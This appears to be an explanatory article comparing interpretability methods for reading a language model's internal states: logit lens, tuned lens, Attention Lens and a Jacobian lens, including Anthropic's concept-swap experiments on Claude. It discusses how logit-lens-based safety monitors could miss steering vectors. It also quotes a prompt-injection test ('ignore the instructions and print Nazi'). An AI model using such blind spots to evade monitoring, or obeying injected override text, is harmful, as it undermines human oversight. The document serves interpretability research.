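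Both figures can be correct only if they measure different things. The steered model might write "the city of Paris" or start a new line before the answer, which would pass the five-token test but not the lens's single-token test. The lens might also have scored the wrong version of the word, since "Paris" with and without a leading space are different tokens and Nadaf chose one version for each answer in advance. Or the steered runs used for the lens might have had a different strength or layer from the ones that reached 88%. The preprint doesn't include the generated text that would settle the question.

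Nadaf found that some function vectors steered the model correctly more than 90% of the time, even though projecting the vectors themselves into words gave incoherent lists. On average, right answers made up only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens. The best layer for adding a vector was usually well before the layer where the answer became readable, with a median gap of 12 layers where Nadaf could measure both. This fits Todd and colleagues' evidence that function vectors act through later layers.

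A vector can control what a model does even when its word list means nothing to a reader. Nadaf warns that safety monitors based on the logit lens could miss this kind of steering. The concern is reasonable for a monitor that reads only the layers soon after the vector is added, but the evidence doesn't show that the answer stays hidden all the way to the output.

A strong vector, like the trained direction in the name circuit, may change the answer by a route that the unmodified model doesn't use.

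### Why an accurate projection can mislead

A projection can be accurate about a component's direct effect and still mislead a reader about its role. In the toy model, "Mary" has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "John" has (0, 1). Suppose the middle layers store the names the other way round and a later layer swaps them back. A head in a middle layer writes (0, 2), which a projection reads as "John". The later layer adds (2, −2) in response. The sum is (2, 0), which raises Mary's logit by 2.

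Projecting the head's output gives +2 for John, which is the head's direct effect. The later layer cancels that effect, and the head's overall effect is to promote Mary. In this example, the model using different directions in its middle layers and the head acting indirectly through a later component are the same problem.

A full tuned lens could correct the reading with a matrix that swaps the two coordinates. Nadaf's version couldn't, because it only adds the same shift to every input and rescales each coordinate separately, which leaves the first coordinate of (0, 2) at zero. Its failure on 13 of the 14 cases therefore doesn't rule out that the middle layers store answers in directions that mix the coordinates differently.

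Erasure causes a different mistake. Suppose an early head writes (2, −0.5) for a neuron in the next layer to use, and a later head removes it by writing (−2, 0.5). Direct logit attribution credits the early head with +2.5 points of logit difference in favour of Mary and the later head with −2.5. The later head is only removing information that the model no longer uses, but a reader would probably conclude that the two heads push towards different answers.

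To tell erasure from disagreement, a researcher has to ablate the earlier component and check whether the later one's contribution disappears too. If we remove the early head, the later head has nothing to erase and writes nothing, so the logit difference stays the same, apart from whatever the neuron did with the information. Removing only the later head lets the early head's output reach the end of the model, which raises the difference by 2.5.

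Other components have no direct effect that can be read as words. For example, the neurons that regulate the model's confidence through the final normalisation favour no particular word, so better translation between layers wouldn't turn their outputs into useful word lists.

### Training a translation for each layer or head

The usual tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a linear map for each layer, trained so that the unembedded result matches the model's final prediction. It can correct for directions that change between layers, but it requires training new maps for every model, and the maps learn to use any information that helps predict the output. For example, when a model is computing the capital of the state containing Dallas, the residual stream may represent "Texas" at some layer. A map trained to match the final answer can learn that this pattern usually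 comes before "Austin", and show "Austin" before the model has computed it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic found that on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens often skipped that step and showed the output. They found it less useful than the uncorrected logit lens for studying such steps.

In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to attention heads. They argue that the unembedding matrix is poorly suited to the outputs of individual heads, because it is trained only on the complete residual stream after the last layer. They trained a separate matrix for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, so that the word scores it produced from the head's output matched the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

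This takes a lot of computation for a small model. Each matrix has about 38 million parameters, so the full set has about 5.5 billion, roughly 44 times as many as GPT-2 small. Training took about 1,200 GPU hours for each layer's 12 heads, or about 14,400 in total. Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that neighbouring layers might be able to share matrices, but they hadn't tested this.

The trained lists are easier to read. GPT-2 small completed a sentence about the party of the first Black president of the United States with "Ku Klux Klan". The lens for head 9.8 listed "Confederacy" and "Confederate" among its top 50 words, and the researchers suggest this head could be a source of the racial bias. When they asked the model to correct a sentence's grammar, then told it to ignore the instructions and print "Nazi", the same head's list changed from common function words to words such as "German",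 "Reich" and "Holocaust".

These lists don't show that the head caused either output. The unembedding matrix already gives a head's direct effect on each logit, apart from the error that normalisation introduces. The trained matrix measures which final predictions tend to accompany a given output from the head, whether or not later components use it. If a head only marks that a text is about Germany, its matrix can learn to predict German words because they often follow. The second prompt contained the word "Nazi", so a head that responded to that word could produce the list without affecting the answer.

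Sakarvadia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the lenses reflect what the heads contribute to the prediction, and they call such a test essential. They also suspect that matching the final prediction may be the wrong goal, and propose training the lenses to find what is relevant to the prompt instead. Ablating head 9.8 would be a simpler first step. If the head is a source of the biased completion, removing it should make that completion less likely.

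### Reading a vector by its average effect

The Anthropic researchers propose a method that doesn't train a translation to match predictions. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the stream at one layer would affect the final stream, and so takes account of what later layers do. The effects of all such small changes form a matrix called a Jacobian. For layer *ℓ*, the researchers average this matrix over 1,000 prompts:

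*J*(*ℓ*) = average of (change in the final stream at a position ÷ change in the stream at layer *ℓ* at the same or an earlier position)

They then apply the average matrix to the stream vector *h* and continue with the model's usual normalisation and unembedding matrix *U*:

word scores = *U* × normalise(*J*(*ℓ*) *h*)

If *J*(*ℓ*) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. In the toy model with swapped names, adding 1 to the second coordinate in the middle layer adds 1 to the first coordinate of the final stream. The Jacobian therefore swaps the coordinates and turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), which correctly gives +2 for Mary.

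Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency from an effect specific to one context. A vector that represents "soccer" might make the model more likely to output "ball" in one sentence and "Brazil" in another, but over many contexts it should most consistently promote "soccer". The average also includes effects on later tokens, so the lens can detect a word that the model may output at some point but isn't about to output next.

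Averaging over contexts can hide a direction's effect if it raises a word's score in half of them and lowers it in the other half. Measuring only small changes can also miss an effect. A neuron that switches on a later head only when its output crosses a threshold might have almost no measured effect, because a slight change on either side of the threshold does nothing. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens doesn't need training, but calculating its matrices takes many backward passes through the model.

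The researchers mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, and repeated key experiments on other Claude models. In one experiment, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copied word "crookedly", the lens's top words went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then to "seven". In the final layers, they switched to the next piece of "crookedly". None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's output.

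The logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers, and the researchers still consider the logit lens quite useful. The Jacobian lens gives readable results at earlier layers, but in roughly the first third of the model its lists are also mostly noise.

### Changing the words in the lens

To check that these readings correspond to something the model uses, the researchers exchanged one word's direction for another's. For each word, the lens defines a vector in the residual stream. Let *s* and *t* be the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby". If they are perpendicular and of length one, the swap is

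new *h* = *h* + (*h* · *t* − *h* · *s*) *s* + (*h* · *s* − *h* · *t*) *t*

If the stream contains 3 units of "soccer" and 1 unit of "rugby", it contains 1 unit of "soccer" and 3 units of "rugby" afterwards, and everything else stays the same. Real word vectors aren't exactly perpendicular, so the researchers use a version of the formula that allows for their overlap.

When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". After the swap, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, choosing new words that weren't already among the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the swap moved the new word into the top five.

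The researchers recognise that this result follows partly from their method. They defined each word vector by its average effect on output words, so adding one should promote its word. They therefore also tested whether other ways of representing the same concept would work equally well.

For each concept, they recorded the stream just before Claude answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the resulting vector with a combination of 16 word vectors from the lens. This readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder for about 93%. After scaling both to the same size, they repeated the swaps:

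| What the researchers swapped | New word reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 88% |
| Readable part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the readable part. The remainder could cause later layers to write the concept back into readable directions. When the researchers prevented this by holding those directions at their original values, the effect fell to zero.

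A second set of experiments tested concepts the model wasn't about to name. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. Claude did not report lightning until the point in its answer where it named the thought. Across many concepts, it identified the added one in most trials. Again, the readable part worked nearly as well as the word vectors, and the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength.

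These experiments are good evidence that the lens finds directions that control what Claude reports, but weaker evidence about everything else Claude computes. The researchers separated out the readable part by choosing directions with strong average effects on words, and then measured effects on words, so the test favoured that part. The remaining 93% could matter for grammar, for tracking the structure of a document, or for how the model uses the concept later. The researchers report that Claude can still speak fluently and understand its input when they suppress the readable directions, although it struggles with more complex reasoning.

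Across ordinary activations, the readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. The 5% result shows that variance isn't the same as importance, but a list of words from the lens still describes only a small part of what the stream contains. The basic lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so it has no direct entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, outside researchers can't repeat the main interventions, though Neuronpedia provides lens readings for open models.

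One of the paper's experiments shows that even this lens can miss information the model is using. The researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the word, it answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top ten words anywhere in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. Claude must have used the grammatical information in the first case too, even though the lens did not show it in words.
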